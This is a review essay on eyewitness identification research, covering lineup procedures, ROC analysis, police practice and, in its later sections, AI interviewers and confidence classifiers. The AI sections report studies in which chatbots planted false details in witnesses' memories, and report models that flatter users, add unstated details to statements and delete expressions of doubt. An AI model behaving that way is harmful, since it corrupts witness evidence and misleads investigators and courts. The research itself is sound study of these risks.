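Lindsay and Wells proposed the sequential lineup in 1985. They suspected that witnesses who see all the faces together, as in the traditional simultaneous lineup, compare them and pick whoever looks most like the culprit, even if the culprit is not there. In a sequential lineup, the witness sees one face at a time and says yes or no to each. The original version stopped at the first yes.

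An early experiment on sequential lineups produced fewer identifications of innocent suspects than simultaneous lineups did, and only slightly fewer of culprits. Kaesler, Dunn and colleagues (2020) recount in *Do sequential lineups impair underlying discriminability?* that many later studies found the same pattern, and that police in Canada, the United Kingdom and about 30% of American jurisdictions adopted some form of the sequential lineup.

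Most of these studies compared procedures by their diagnosticity ratio, which is the share of culprits identified divided by the share of innocent suspects identified. But this ratio rises whenever witnesses become more cautious, even if they are no better at telling guilty people from innocent ones. The experiment by Ayala and colleagues on viewing distance illustrates this. The table below uses the counts that Wixted and Mickes report, with the usual estimate that one in six wrong choices in lineups without the culprit falls on the innocent suspect.

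| Identifications counted | Faces together: culprits identified | Faces together: innocent suspects identified | One at a time: culprits identified | One at a time: innocent suspects identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64.4% | 6.7% | 55.8% | 7.0% |
| Medium or high confidence | 45.5% | 2.1% | 40.4% | 3.0% |
| High confidence only | 29.8% | 0.6% | 24.5% | 1.0% |

When the faces appeared together, the diagnosticity ratio was about 10 for all identifications and nearly 50 for those made by witnesses who were at least 90% sure. Both ratios come from the same witnesses, so the higher one reflects the exclusion of less confident choices rather than better memory. A procedure that makes witnesses reluctant to choose can raise its ratio in the same way. Its identifications are more trustworthy, but the police miss more culprits, and they could get a similar result from an ordinary lineup by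 disregarding hesitant choices.

Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) analysis separates witnesses' caution from their ability to tell guilty suspects from innocent ones. Researchers plot the share of culprits identified against the share of innocent suspects identified, with one point for each row of the table, and join the points into a curve. When witnesses are more cautious, they identify fewer of both, which is a move down the same curve. When they are better at telling the two apart, the whole curve is higher, because they identify more culprits for the same share of innocent suspects. In this experiment the curve was higher when the faces appeared together than when they appeared one at a time. In every row, witnesses identified more culprits and fewer innocent suspects when they saw the faces together.

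In a meta-analysis by Clark and colleagues, warning witnesses that the culprit may be absent made them more cautious but no better at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones. There is still a good case for giving the warning if convicting an innocent person is worse than failing to convict a guilty one.

Wixted and Mickes also find an advantage for simultaneous lineups in the Houston data. They measure how well witnesses can tell guilty from innocent people by comparing how closely each group matches the witness's memory, on average. They estimate the difference in Houston at 2.93 standard deviations for simultaneous lineups and 2.03 for sequential ones. In the experiment by Ayala and colleagues, the figures were 1.96 and 1.69. Wixted and Mickes attribute the advantage to what witnesses learn by comparing faces. If everyone in the lineup has short dark hair, a witness who sees them together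 can tell that hair is no help and concentrate on features that differ. Lindsay and Wells take nearly the opposite view, that comparison does harm.

Kaesler and colleagues are less convinced that witnesses are better at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones when faces appear together. They fitted mathematical models of both procedures to older studies, eight recent ones and a new experiment. Witnesses were more cautious in sequential lineups, but their underlying ability to tell guilty from innocent differed little or not at all. They also show that a sequential lineup can have a lower ROC curve simply because it stops at the first yes, so a witness who wrongly picks the second face never sees the culprit in position five, however well they remember him.

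That doesn't explain the results from Houston or from Ayala and colleagues, because in both studies the witnesses saw every face. The explanation also matters little to a police force, which needs the procedure that works better. Wixted and Mickes report that when laboratory studies using ROC analysis have found a significant difference, it has favoured simultaneous lineups, though some have found none. Simultaneous lineups therefore probably have a small advantage, but it makes little difference to someone judging a single confident identification. If half the lineups contain the culprit, the last row of the table implies that about 98% of confident identifications of a suspect are correct with simultaneous lineups and 96% with sequential ones.

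### Filler choices and rejections as evidence

A witness who picks a filler or rejects the lineup also gives evidence about the suspect. The next table shows how often each response occurred in the same experiment's simultaneous lineups, and how likely the suspect is to be guilty after each response at two base rates, including the 35% that Wixted and Mickes estimate for Houston.

| Witness's response | If the suspect is guilty | If the suspect is innocent | Probability of guilt, base rate 50% | Probability of guilt, base rate 35% |
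|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the suspect | 64.4% | 6.7% | 91% | 84% |
| Picks a filler | 15.2% | 33.7% | 31% | 20% |
| Rejects the lineup | 20.4% | 59.5% | 26% | 16% |

The likelihood ratio of each response is the first percentage in its row divided by the second. It is about 9.5 for picking the suspect, 0.45 for picking a filler and 0.34 for rejecting the lineup. A ratio below 1 is evidence of innocence, so even a filler pick lowers the probability of guilt from a 50% base rate to 31%.

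A witness's mistaken choice of someone else in the lineup counts in the suspect's favour, because witnesses who have the culprit in front of them often pick him, which leaves fewer to pick anyone else. The exact figures apply only to this experiment, in which many participants saw the culprit from far away. A witness with a good view would be more likely to recognise him, so that witness's rejection of the lineup should be stronger evidence that the suspect is innocent.

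Police records are less complete when a witness identifies nobody. In Amendola and colleagues' survey of American police agencies, 99% required officers to document the witness's confidence after an identification, but only 86% required it when the witness identified nobody. If a file leaves out the witnesses who rejected the suspect, a later reader will think the case against him is stronger than it is.

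### One test for each suspect

In 2021 Wixted, Wells, Loftus and Garrett argued that police should test a witness's memory of a suspect only once, even if the first lineup produces a hesitant identification or none. According to the Association for Psychological Science's summary of their reasoning, a witness who studies a lineup forms a new memory of every face in it, so a suspect's face will seem more familiar the second time even if he is innocent. This can happen even if the police run both lineups perfectly. Cotton's face may have seemed more familiar to Thompson for this reason.

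A second identification of the same suspect adds little to the first. *The effects of repeated lineups and delay on eyewitness identification* reports Hinz and Pezdek's finding that witnesses who had seen an innocent suspect in one lineup were more likely to identify him in another. Steblay and colleagues found that witnesses often repeated a mistake from the first lineup in the second when the suspect was the only person in both. Familiarity may not fully explain these results, since people also like to be consistent and may stand by their first choice.

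Charles Don Flores was convicted of murder in Texas mainly because the court relied on a later test of a witness's memory. She had not identified him in the first lineup, but she did so confidently at trial. He was still on death row in 2021. Wixted and his co-authors argue that her evidence points to his innocence, because she rejected the lineup when her memory was freshest and her original description did not fit him. At trial, it was also obvious to her that he was the defendant.

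*Individual differences in eyewitness accuracy across multiple lineups of faces* proposes testing a witness with several lineups instead. In its experiments, most people were right about any given lineup, but most were not right about all six they saw, so several lineups might show how well a witness knows a face. The inconsistency is a good reason to be careful with a single choice. But in a real case, a witness who keeps picking the same man may be remembering him from the previous lineup, and the police could not tell. Testing only once is safer, although the police then can't make up for a badly run lineup by holding a better one.

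### The 2020 recommendations and current practice

In 2020 the American Psychology-Law Society updated its advice. Six researchers, including Wells and Wixted, wrote the new paper, according to Newswise. They kept four recommendations from 1998, on fillers, instructions, double-blind administration and confidence statements, and added five. The police should:

- interview the witness before the lineup and record what they say
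- have evidence against a suspect before putting him in a lineup
- record the whole procedure on video
- avoid testing a witness's memory of the same suspect again
- avoid showups, in which the witness sees the suspect alone, whenever a lineup is possible

Requiring evidence beforehand makes identifications more trustworthy because it raises the base rate.

Amendola and colleagues think the criticism of showups goes too far. They point out that the patrol officers who hold them often know only a description of the culprit, and may have no view about whether the person they stopped is guilty. Confident showup identifications were right 97% of the time in one pilot study, but 75% to 85% of the time in three laboratory studies. *ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions* reports that showups have consistently done worse than lineups in ROC comparisons. The advice to prefer a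 lineup therefore seems right, provided the lineup is fair. In the experiment by Key and colleagues, the quickest and most confident witnesses were as accurate in showups as in fair lineups, and more accurate in showups than in biased lineups.

In 2001, no American jurisdiction used double-blind lineups, but by 2017 eight states required them by law and several others had adopted them by other means, according to Wixted and Wells. The survey by Amendola and colleagues gives a broader picture of photo lineups. Its report is dated December 2025, but the agencies answered in 2021, mostly about their practice in 2019.

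| Practice in photo lineups | Agencies reporting it |
|---|---|
| Have a written policy | 92% |
| Allow only one suspect per lineup | 88% |
| Warn that the culprit may be absent | 86% |
| Ask for a confidence statement | 84% |
| Forbid officers to give feedback | 63% |
| Require a video recording | 48% |
| Ask whether someone has already shown the witness a photograph of the suspect | 43% |

Some of these figures are a clear improvement on a comparable survey published in 2013, in which only 36% of agencies had a written policy on photo lineups and 21% required video. The share that warned witnesses was 84% in the earlier survey and has barely changed.

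Amendola and colleagues acknowledge that their survey questions could not establish how many agencies use blind administrators. Asked who knew which photograph showed the suspect, 55% of agencies named the case detective, 27% the administrator and 5% the prosecutor, while 13% said that none of them did. The researchers treat the 13% as the agencies that probably run double-blind lineups. That figure could be too low, because a lineup is still double-blind if the detective knows which photograph shows the suspect but a colleague who does not know runs it.

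Police practice has also fallen behind the research on how to present the faces. Sixty-one percent of agencies used only sequential lineups and 24% used only simultaneous ones. Only about a third of agencies knew of the evidence that sequential lineups may have no advantage. The International Association of Chiefs of Police's model policy, *Eyewitness Identification policy*, accepts both methods without recommending either over the other, while a Minnesota police policy, *Eyewitness Identification Procedures* (2020), requires sequential lineups with a blind or blinded administrator. Outside the United States, *Identification Performance During Quarantine by COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that police in parts of Latin America still use repeated lineups.

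The true figures for the United States may be lower than the survey suggests. Only 187 of the 839 agencies replied, and fewer than 90 answered many of the detailed questions. Amendola and colleagues argue that a low response rate need not bias a factual survey, but agencies that follow the rules may have been more willing to describe their practices. Most respondents were senior officers, who know the policy but may not know what happens in each lineup. The answers also don't show how far practice has changed since 2019. Anyone judging an identification from 2025 or 2026 therefore cannot assume that the police followed the rules, and needs a record of that lineup, preferably on video.

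## What happens when an AI system takes the statement?

An officer who runs a lineup can inadvertently influence the witness, and so can software that interviews a witness. The software chooses the questions, replies to the answers and sometimes writes the statement. If it introduces a wrong detail and the witness repeats that detail, the software receives its own mistake as a first-person report.

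Police forces are already interested in such software. According to May and Milne's *Investigative interviews are key to solving crimes*, a 2025 review of the criminal courts in England and Wales proposed more use of AI in policing, including in interviews, and the British government launched a national AI centre for policing in June 2026. Chatbots could hold first interviews, and other tools could suggest open questions to an interviewing officer. May and Milne, who study police interviewing, think AI is entering investigations without acceptable scientific standards. Much of the experimental evidence also comes from models released between 2022 and 2024, which are now old.

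### A chatbot designed to mislead

In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) were the first to show that a conversation with a language model can lead witnesses to report things they never saw. They showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery at a shop and divided them into four groups of 50. One group answered no questions before the memory test. Another filled in an online form with 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained something false. One of these asked about a security camera in front of the shop "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. A third group got the same questions from a chatbot that followed a fixed script.

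The last group got the questions from a chatbot that used GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, to comment on each answer. Chan and colleagues had instructed it to confirm the false details. When a witness said yes to the question about the camera, the chatbot called the answer correct, added that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle, and praised the witness's attention to detail. All participants then took a memory test and repeated it a week later.

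| Group | False details reported at once | False details reported a week later | Confidence score at once (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 10.8% | 20.4% | 0.48 |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% | 0.84 |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% | 0.81 |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% | 1.02 |

The percentages are shares of answers, so the average person in the GPT-4 group accepted 1.82 of the five false details. A week later, that group's figure was almost the same, but the figure for people who had answered no misleading questions had nearly doubled, probably in part because the first memory test included questions about the false details, such as whether one of the robbers had a tattoo. The gap between the two groups shrank from about 26 percentage points to 16.

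The confidence scores are harder to interpret. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes", and any answer above the midpoint counted as a false memory, with a confidence score of 1, 2 or 3. Some group averages were below 1, which is possible only if people without false memories counted as zero. The GPT-4 group's higher score may therefore mean that more of its members had false memories, not that they were surer of each one. After a week, its score was still higher than that of the group asked no questions (1.12 against 0.68). Confidence in true memories did not differ between the groups.

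The experiment shows that a chatbot can distort memory when its questions and replies are designed to mislead, but not that ordinary chatbot interviews have the same effect. It also had no human interviewer who asked the same questions and gave the same replies, so it can't show that a machine distorts memory more than a person would. Based on this and two related studies, MIT Media Lab, where most of the research team worked, attributes to AI "an unprecedented capacity to shape and distort human memory". That goes beyond the evidence, since older research had already found that confirming feedback in witness interviews increases false memories.

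Some participants may also have changed their answers but not their memories. They believed they were talking to a police chatbot, and it told them what the evidence showed. A person who trusts the police may confirm a tattoo they don't remember, and participants were not asked where each detail had come from.

### False details in conversations, summaries and pictures

In a later experiment, described in *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) had 180 people read an article. Each person then did nothing further, read an honest or a misleading summary of it, or discussed it with an honest or a misleading chatbot. The misleading chatbot mixed false points with true ones. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, each of the five groups had 36 people, the model was a version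 of GPT-4o from August 2024, and the articles were about elections in Thailand, drug development and shoplifting in the United Kingdom.

People who had talked to the misleading chatbot wrongly remembered more false points as part of the article than any other group did, and remembered the fewest true ones. The honest chatbot did not have this effect, so the harm came from the false content rather than from chatting itself. It is less clear whether the misleading summary did harm. According to the study's abstract, it increased false memories, but Hedrih reports that the increase could have been due to chance.

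The misleading chatbot also left people less confident in their memories. It slipped in false points without confirming anyone's answers, so some participants may have noticed a conflict with the article and begun to doubt themselves. Their lower confidence would then give a listener some warning that the memory could be wrong. However, these participants were remembering a text they had just read, which is a different task from recalling an event they had witnessed.

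Pictures can have a similar effect. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) gave 200 people two minutes to look through 24 photographs. After a short computer game, one group saw the same photographs again. A second group saw a set in which Adobe Photoshop's AI tools had changed 12 of them, for example by adding a military vehicle or altering a woman's expression. The other two groups saw five-second videos made with Luma's Dream Machine, a video generator, from the original photographs for one group and the edited set for the other.

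The memory test asked only about the original photographs. For the 12 photographs the researchers had chosen to edit, people who had seen the originals twice gave false answers 18.9% of the time. The rate was 31.4% after edited photographs and 38.7% after videos made from edited photographs. The rate after videos made from unedited photographs was 23.7%, which was not clearly different from 18.9%.

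The images in the second set were labelled as enhanced, and the instructions called them filtered versions. People still made these mistakes, but there was no unlabelled group, so it is unclear whether the label helped a little. With five seconds per photograph, many participants had probably never noticed the detail in question, and the edited version supplied it. A police officer who shows a witness an AI-sharpened security camera image before taking a statement could cause the same kind of error, but the experiment did not test that.

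### Possible gains from an AI interviewer

A chatbot can also help witnesses, most clearly by questioning them early when no officer is free. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, people who gave an early account to a chatbot were more accurate and gave more detail in later interviews. They got 89% of the details right, compared with 85% for people who had given no early account. An early account to a human interviewer helped about as much, so the gain came from early recall rather than from the chatbot itself. ChatCharlie asked fixed questions and did not comment on the content of the answers, so it lacked most of the GPT-4 chatbot's opportunities to mislead witnesses.

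People who talked to a human interviewer were more confident in their first accounts than those who used the chatbot (3.5 against 2.8 on a five-point scale), although both groups recalled about the same amount correctly. The human interviewers made friendly conversation first, which may have made people more confident. If so, a chatbot that skips the friendly conversation could give a less inflated record of confidence. But people's confidence in their whole account did not predict their accuracy a week later.

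An interviewer's appearance can also change how much witnesses say. In the 2023 experiment *Look into my eyes*, adults described an event to an on-screen avatar. They gave an average of 26.7 correct and 3.2 incorrect details when the avatar had no face, and 22.9 correct and 2.4 incorrect when it looked human. Accuracy was about 89% and 90%, respectively. The faceless avatar seems to have lowered people's threshold for reporting a detail without improving their memory. Telling them they were talking to a computer rather than a person made no difference to the number of correct details.

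Longer accounts are not necessarily better. *Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026) compared a small AI model with trained but non-expert human interviewers in text chats with 41 students. The AI asked more than twice as many questions and drew about 65% more text from each student in a similar time. The researchers measured how specific and relevant the answers were, but not whether they were true.

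In *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers*, Sun, Pang and colleagues (2025) did check the answers. They showed 78 children aged six to eight a short video of a man and a child playing a game. In the interviews, held in 2023, university students without interview training questioned 38 of the children over a video call. For the other 40, ChatGPT-3.5 wrote the questions during the interview and a researcher read them aloud.

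The two kinds of interview produced about the same number of different correct details, 8.5 with ChatGPT and 7.5 with the students. ChatGPT asked only about 11 questions, while the students asked about 23, so it got nearly twice as many new correct details per question. Its rate was higher partly because its interviews were shorter, and the first few questions usually bring out most of what a child will say. In both groups, the children reported only about a tenth of the details in the video. ChatGPT's interviews also contained fewer false details in total, but not fewer per question.

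ChatGPT's questions were not especially good. It was instructed to always use open questions, yet 63% of its questions were closed, compared with 58% of the students'. Only one of its 435 questions was a fully open one like "Tell me about his hat". It took 8.6 seconds on average to produce the next question, while the students took 3.5. Sun and colleagues think the longer pause may have given children time to remember more, but they did not test this.

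Newer work suggests that both the model and its instructions matter. *Large Language Model (LLM) and Human Performance in Child Investigative Interviewing*, from December 2025, asked models and people to write the next question for interview excerpts. With instructions adapted to language models, GPT-4 used more open invitations than psychologists did. Llama-2, a 2023 model from Meta, did not always do better than the human participants.

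However, writing a good question for an excerpt is easier than running a whole interview. *Testing large language model capability in building rapport and interviewing children* (2026) separated the friendly opening conversation from the questions about the event. When all the children got the same memory questions, they recalled the event more accurately after an opening led by a model than after one led by a person. When the model wrote the memory questions, it used fewer open prompts than trained interviewers. Each of its questions brought out more correct details, but the children also made more mistakes about central details, which an investigation needs most. The researchers advise against letting such systems interview children on their own. For now, it would be better to let the model help a child relax and leave the questions about the event to a trained person.

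### Help with writing a statement

Witnesses can also ask a chatbot to help them write their statements. Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Me What I Missed*, showed 28 people a silent 36-second security video of a robbery and asked them to prepare a witness statement with GPT-4. Thirteen used the model without special instructions. The other 15 used a version that followed guidance for questioning eyewitnesses, with open follow-up questions and no leading ones. An hour after finishing their statements, the participants answered 50 factual questions about the video.

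Both groups averaged about 24 right answers. Because everyone had used GPT-4 and nobody had taken a memory test beforehand, the study can't show whether GPT-4 was harmless. It was also too small to detect anything but a large effect, so the guidance may still make a difference.

People who had used the ordinary version judged the intruder in the robbery more harshly than the guided group did, averaging 8.2 compared with 10.0 on a scale from 3 to 21, where lower scores are harsher. Zhou and colleagues suggest that free conversation with the model strengthened people's existing bias. But they measured four kinds of opinion, and only this one differed significantly (*p* = .043). If there were no real differences and the four tests were independent, at least one would still reach significance about 19% of the time. Their follow-up interviews are more informative, because participants described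 how the model had affected what they wrote.

### Four ways a model can change a report

A model can build a false assumption into its question. In Chan and colleagues' study, misleading questions on an online form, with no comment on the answers, raised the share of false details from 10.8% to 21.6%. Results were not clearly different when a scripted chatbot delivered the same questions, so the chat format seems to add little to the effect.

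Models may also write leading questions without being told to, though this is an inference. A model that misreads an earlier answer, or expects a robbery to involve a getaway car, could carry the mistake into its next question. The guidance in Zhou and colleagues' study would not fully prevent this. It favoured "What color was the vehicle?" over "Was the vehicle red?", but the first question is still leading if the witness never mentioned a vehicle.

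An AI system's agreement can work as feedback to a witness. In Chan and colleagues' experiment, the GPT-4 chatbot asked the same questions as the scripted one but also replied to the answers. The share of false details was 36.4% with the GPT-4 chatbot, compared with 26.8% with the scripted one. This is good evidence that replies matter, but these replies combined agreement with praise, extra details and claims about the evidence, so the effect of agreement alone is unclear.

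The chatbot's replies also went beyond agreeing with witnesses. One witness wrote, "I'm not sure there was a robber with a tattoo." The chatbot answered that this did not match its records and that few people had noticed the tattoo, and the witness later reported having seen it. A chatbot that only agreed would have accepted the witness's doubt. Its agreement would reinforce both right and wrong answers, much as a police officer's approval can make witnesses more confident whether they are correct or mistaken.

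Models tend to agree with users. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. That study covered judgements about behaviour, not memories. *Capturing Inner Experience At Scale* (2026) describes an AI interviewer that asks people what was in their minds when a beeper sounded. Its developers had to put much of their effort into making it question people where a standard model would confirm what they said. They have not yet tested whether the resulting reports are more faithful.

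May and Milne write that in their ongoing research, AI systems that validate and elaborate on people's accounts make recall less accurate and increase errors. That would make the problem much more relevant to ordinary chatbots, but May and Milne give no figures and have not described the experiments.

Even a neutral chatbot may seem to agree with a witness. One participant who used Zhou and colleagues' guided version said that it had encouraged them to speak and "didn't say I was wrong", so they assumed their account was right. The chatbot had not seen the video, so it could not have known whether the account was accurate. An AI interviewer without access to the case file resembles a blind lineup administrator. It can't steer a witness towards the police's suspect, but the witness may still take its silence or politeness as confirmation. If the police give it the file, it could also steer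 the witness towards their suspect.

A model can also add details of its own. The experiments with the misleading chatbot and the edited pictures show that people take up false details from AI systems, but the researchers had planted those details. Zhou and colleagues' interviews give examples of GPT-4 adding details without being told to. One participant noticed that it had mentioned voices when the video was silent, and had it correct the text. The participant was less sure about other additions and "just didn't know how to correct it".

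According to Zhou and colleagues, people had most trouble with plausible mistakes, such as the number of people present or the colour of their clothes, and tended to blame their own memories. Research on the misinformation effect would predict this, since people resist a false detail only if they notice that it is wrong. The model can also suggest a detail by asking about it. It asked one participant whether the intruder had an accomplice as a lookout, and the participant welcomed the question as a reminder of something they might have missed. Nobody counted how many wrong details reached the final statements, so the examples show that the problem occurs but not how often.

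Finally, a model can remove signs of doubt from a statement, even if the witness's memory doesn't change. This is the least tested of the four. One participant in the guided group reported starting with a sentence saying that a person had possibly fallen, then changing it to "a person wearing black pants fell" after the model's questions. The new sentence may be true, and the questions may have helped the participant remember, but a reader can no longer see that the participant was once unsure whether anyone fell.

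Some participants submitted statements that GPT-4 had written entirely, and one complained that GPT-4's version read like a script. In the study by Paulo, Albuquerque and Bull, hedged statements were correct less often than unqualified ones, so a model that deletes a "maybe" makes a detail look more reliable than it is. None of these experiments measured how often models delete hedges or how this affects a reader.

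The same could happen when software turns a recorded interview into a police report. May and Milne distinguish errors of fact from errors of faithfulness, in which the output does not accurately reflect the material the model received. A report that changes "I think he had a knife" to "he had a knife" is unfaithful even if the man did have one. An officer would have to compare the report with the recording to find the change, because checking its facts against other evidence would not reveal it.

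Chatbots make that kind of check easier. The system that Chan and colleagues built saved every message as the participant or the chatbot sent it, so anyone can look up who first mentioned the car. Few conversations between a person and a witness leave such a record. The record is useful only if it stays with the finished statement.

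## Can AI systems tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones?

An AI system that reads a witness's statement could also estimate whether the witness is right. Detectives and jurors make this judgement now, so the system has to be compared with them. Helm and Chen (2025), in *Social Metamemory Judgments in the Legal Context*, measured how well ordinary people judge witnesses' accuracy. In an earlier mock-crime study, witnesses had watched a two-minute video of someone stealing a laptop, then tried about five minutes later to pick the thief from six photographs. They filmed themselves choosing and answering questions, such as how good a view they had and how hard the choice was. Helm and Chen took 40 of these identifications, half of them correct, and showed four to each of 487 American adults.

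The participants accepted 78% of the correct identifications and 37% of the false ones, a likelihood ratio of only about 2. If half of all identifications are correct, a person who accepts one will be right about 68% of the time. Earlier experiments that Helm and Chen review found much the same tendency to believe witnesses too readily. In one from 2000, students correctly judged 73% of true identifications but only 51% of false ones, which is about chance.

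Participants who were more confident in their verdicts were more often right about correct identifications, but not about false ones. A confident juror may therefore persuade the others to believe a mistaken witness. *The confidence-accuracy relationship for lineup decisions holds for the Dutch identification procedure* describes three small experiments in which lineup administrators, who watch the witness choose, rated how reliable the identifications were. In two, the identifications they thought reliable were more often correct, but in the third their ratings had no significant relation to accuracy.

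Instructions did not clearly help Helm and Chen's participants. Some read a warning that a convincing witness can be wrong. Others read that witnesses with low, moderate and high confidence are right about 65%, 75% and 95% of the time, figures based on Wixted and Wells's review. These figures were probably too high for the task, because they are averages for fair conditions and Helm and Chen had selected the identifications so that half were wrong.

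The participants' written explanations suggest how good judges differ from bad ones. Those who got three or four of the four verdicts right often cited what the witness had said about how well they could see, how hard the choice was and how well they remember strangers' faces. One of them distrusted a witness who had chosen by elimination. The less accurate participants inferred more from how detailed and consistent the account was and whether the witness seemed hesitant. The comparison is rough, because 31% of people would get at least three verdicts right by guessing, compared with 63% of the participants.

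Hesitation may still be informative. The thesis *Eyewitness Identifications and Assessments of Them* reports an experiment with more than 500 people in which signs of effort in remembering predicted accuracy, alongside confidence and response time. If hesitation is informative, recordings of witnesses contain useful evidence, which untrained people interpret badly and software might interpret better.

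### What "fairly certain" means

Most of the software so far analyzes only words. Police usually record a witness's confidence in the witness's own words. Pennekamp, Mansour and Batstone (2024), in *Variability in verbal eyewitness confidence*, counted 781 different confidence responses in 1,099 identifications and reduced them to 132 distinct statements. An officer has to judge how sure a "fairly certain" witness is, and knowing that the witness picked the suspect can affect that judgment.

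Greenspan, Lyman and Heaton (2024), in *Assessing Verbal Eyewitness Confidence Statements Using Natural Language Processing*, trained a language model to sort witnesses' statements of confidence into low, medium and high. They started with RoBERTa, a 2019 model trained to predict hidden words in English text from Wikipedia and other websites. They then trained it on statements from three studies in which witnesses had described their confidence in words and also given it as a number. Numbers up to 25% counted as low confidence, 26% to 74% as medium, and 75% or more as high. If a witness said "pretty certain" and put that at 60%, the correct label was "medium". The researchers also added 115 examples containing numbers, so that the model would learn what "100% sure" means. For each new statement, the model calculates a probability for each class and chooses the most probable one.

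The researchers tested the model on 4,541 statements from four other studies. Its confidence classification matched the witness's own numerical rating 71% of the time, and 83% when the only choice was between high and not high. The 71% measures something different from the roughly 70% of identifications that Helm and Chen's participants judged correctly. Those participants had to say whether the witness was right, while the model only had to say how sure the witness was, so labelling a confident but mistaken witness "high" counted as correct.

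No classifier could score 100% on this task, because "pretty confident" means 80% to one witness and 60% to another. In the largest of the four sets, such conflicts limited any classifier to 85%, and the model reached 73%. Greenspan and her co-authors repeated the training with OPT, a model from Meta with about ten times as many parameters, and got similar results. Today's models are far larger than either, but they still can't tell from the words "pretty confident" alone which percentage a witness meant.

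The model's classes tracked accuracy. In one scenario, witnesses whose statements it classed as high confidence were right nearly 90% of the time, compared with about 50% for low confidence, according to the press release *How AI tools can help assess verbal eyewitness statements* (2024). But in the two largest sets, the witnesses' own numerical confidence ratings added information about accuracy that the model's classes lacked. The two smaller sets showed no significant difference, but with 246 and 118 witnesses, one could easily have gone undetected. If the police asked the witness for a numerical rating, it therefore seems better than a model's interpretation of the witness's words. Sorting witnesses into three classes also loses information, since Grabman, Dobolyi and Dodson found that finer confidence scales predict accuracy better than coarse ones.

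A more serious limitation is that Greenspan and colleagues used only witnesses who had picked someone from a lineup that contained the culprit. Every mistaken witness had therefore picked a filler, a mistake the police would have recognized without any software. The results don't show how well the model separates witnesses who identify a guilty suspect from those who identify an innocent one, which is what a court needs to know.

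The researchers also tried the model on 35 phrases from real witnesses in Sacramento, which 84 people had earlier sorted by confidence. The model distinguished the same groups. This is evidence that it interprets real statements much as people do, but not that it can identify which of those witnesses were right.

### Vague statements and stated reasons

Two statements in the same class can differ in how clearly they belong there. Greenspan and her co-authors measure this with what they call confidence entropy, which they calculate from the probability *p* that the model gives each class:

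**confidence entropy = −(*p*(low) log₂ *p*(low) + *p*(medium) log₂ *p*(medium) + *p*(high) log₂ *p*(high))**

The value ranges from 0, when the model puts all the probability on one class, to 1.58, when the three classes are equally likely. The first two rows below come from the paper.

| Statement | Low | Medium | High | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It is him for sure. I am completely, 100% confident." | under 1% | 1% | 99% | 0.10 |
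| "I don't recognize any of them", but "it's absolutely possible he's there" | 37% | 42% | 20% | 1.52 |
| A statement that gives no clue to confidence | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.58 |

Among witnesses who rated their confidence as high, those who expressed it more vaguely, as in "I believe I saw this one," were less often right. But measuring vagueness added little. When the researchers allowed for the witnesses' confidence classes, entropy, the measure of vagueness, explained 0.3% of the remaining variation in accuracy in one set of data and 1.6% in another. When they allowed for the witnesses' exact numbers instead, it explained 0.2% in the first set (barely significant, *p* = .049) and almost nothing in the second. On these results, a listener has little reason to rely on entropy when the witness has given a number.

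Other studies have found witnesses' words more informative. Seale-Carlisle, Grabman and Dodson (2022), in *The language of accurate and inaccurate eyewitnesses*, used machine learning to show that verbal statements contain information about accuracy that numeric confidence ratings don't capture. Gettleman (2026) reached the same conclusion from newer experiments in *A Machine Learning Investigation of Numeric and Verbal Metamemory Judgments*. *Improving the diagnostic value of lineup rejections* (2024) reports the same for witnesses who reject a lineup, a group that Greenspan and colleagues left out.

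The difference probably comes from what the witnesses were asked. Seale-Carlisle and his co-authors analysed statements in which witnesses also gave reasons for their confidence. Greenspan and her co-authors concentrated on confidence alone, because police don't usually collect the reasons. In Gettleman's eyewitness task, the extra information came from combining how sure witnesses said they were with why. If this is right, police could make such software more useful by asking witnesses how they know as well as how sure they are.

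The method also needs testing on real witnesses whose accuracy researchers can estimate. Greenspan's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists a study with Adele Quigley-McBride, accepted by *Scientific Reports*, that uses confidence, decision time and entropy to predict the accuracy of both online and real eyewitnesses.

### "I remember his eyes"

A witness's reasons can mislead a human listener. If one witness says "I'm certain. I remember his eyes" and another says "I'm certain. I remember him", people tend to think the first is less likely to be right. Psychologists call this the featural justification effect, because the witness justifies the identification with a visible feature.

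Helm and Chen's less accurate participants were impressed by detail, which may seem to conflict with the featural justification effect. Those participants watched witnesses answer several questions, while studies of the effect usually show one short statement. Perhaps a single feature sounds like a weak reason for certainty, whereas a long description sounds like a good memory. In both cases, the weight people give to details has little to do with accuracy.

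In *Does Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assistance Mitigate Biased Evaluations of Eyewitness Identifications?*, Kelso, Grabman and colleagues (2025) tested whether advice from an AI system could remove the effect. They showed 1,010 people a series of lineup identifications, each with a confidence statement and a reason, and asked how likely each one was to be correct. One group had no help, a second saw the AI's estimate of the probability that the witness was right, and a third saw that estimate with a graphical explanation. A fourth used a "cognitive forcing" version, designed to make people think before they rely on advice.

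People without AI advice showed the usual bias. The advice eliminated it only among participants who rated the AI as very useful, and those who distrusted the AI remained biased. With all three versions of the advice, people resisted it more when the witness had mentioned a feature. The plain estimate worked better than the more elaborate versions, according to Palo Alto University's *AI and Eyewitness Testimony*.

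This doesn't show that persuading people to trust the AI would remove the bias. Participants judged its usefulness themselves, and some may have called it useful because it agreed with what they already thought. The highly confident witnesses in the experiment were also all correct, so advice that made people believe every confident witness would have looked just as successful, even though it would do harm when a confident witness was wrong. The AI's estimates ranged only from 63% to 86%, so it is unclear how people would react to a much lower one.

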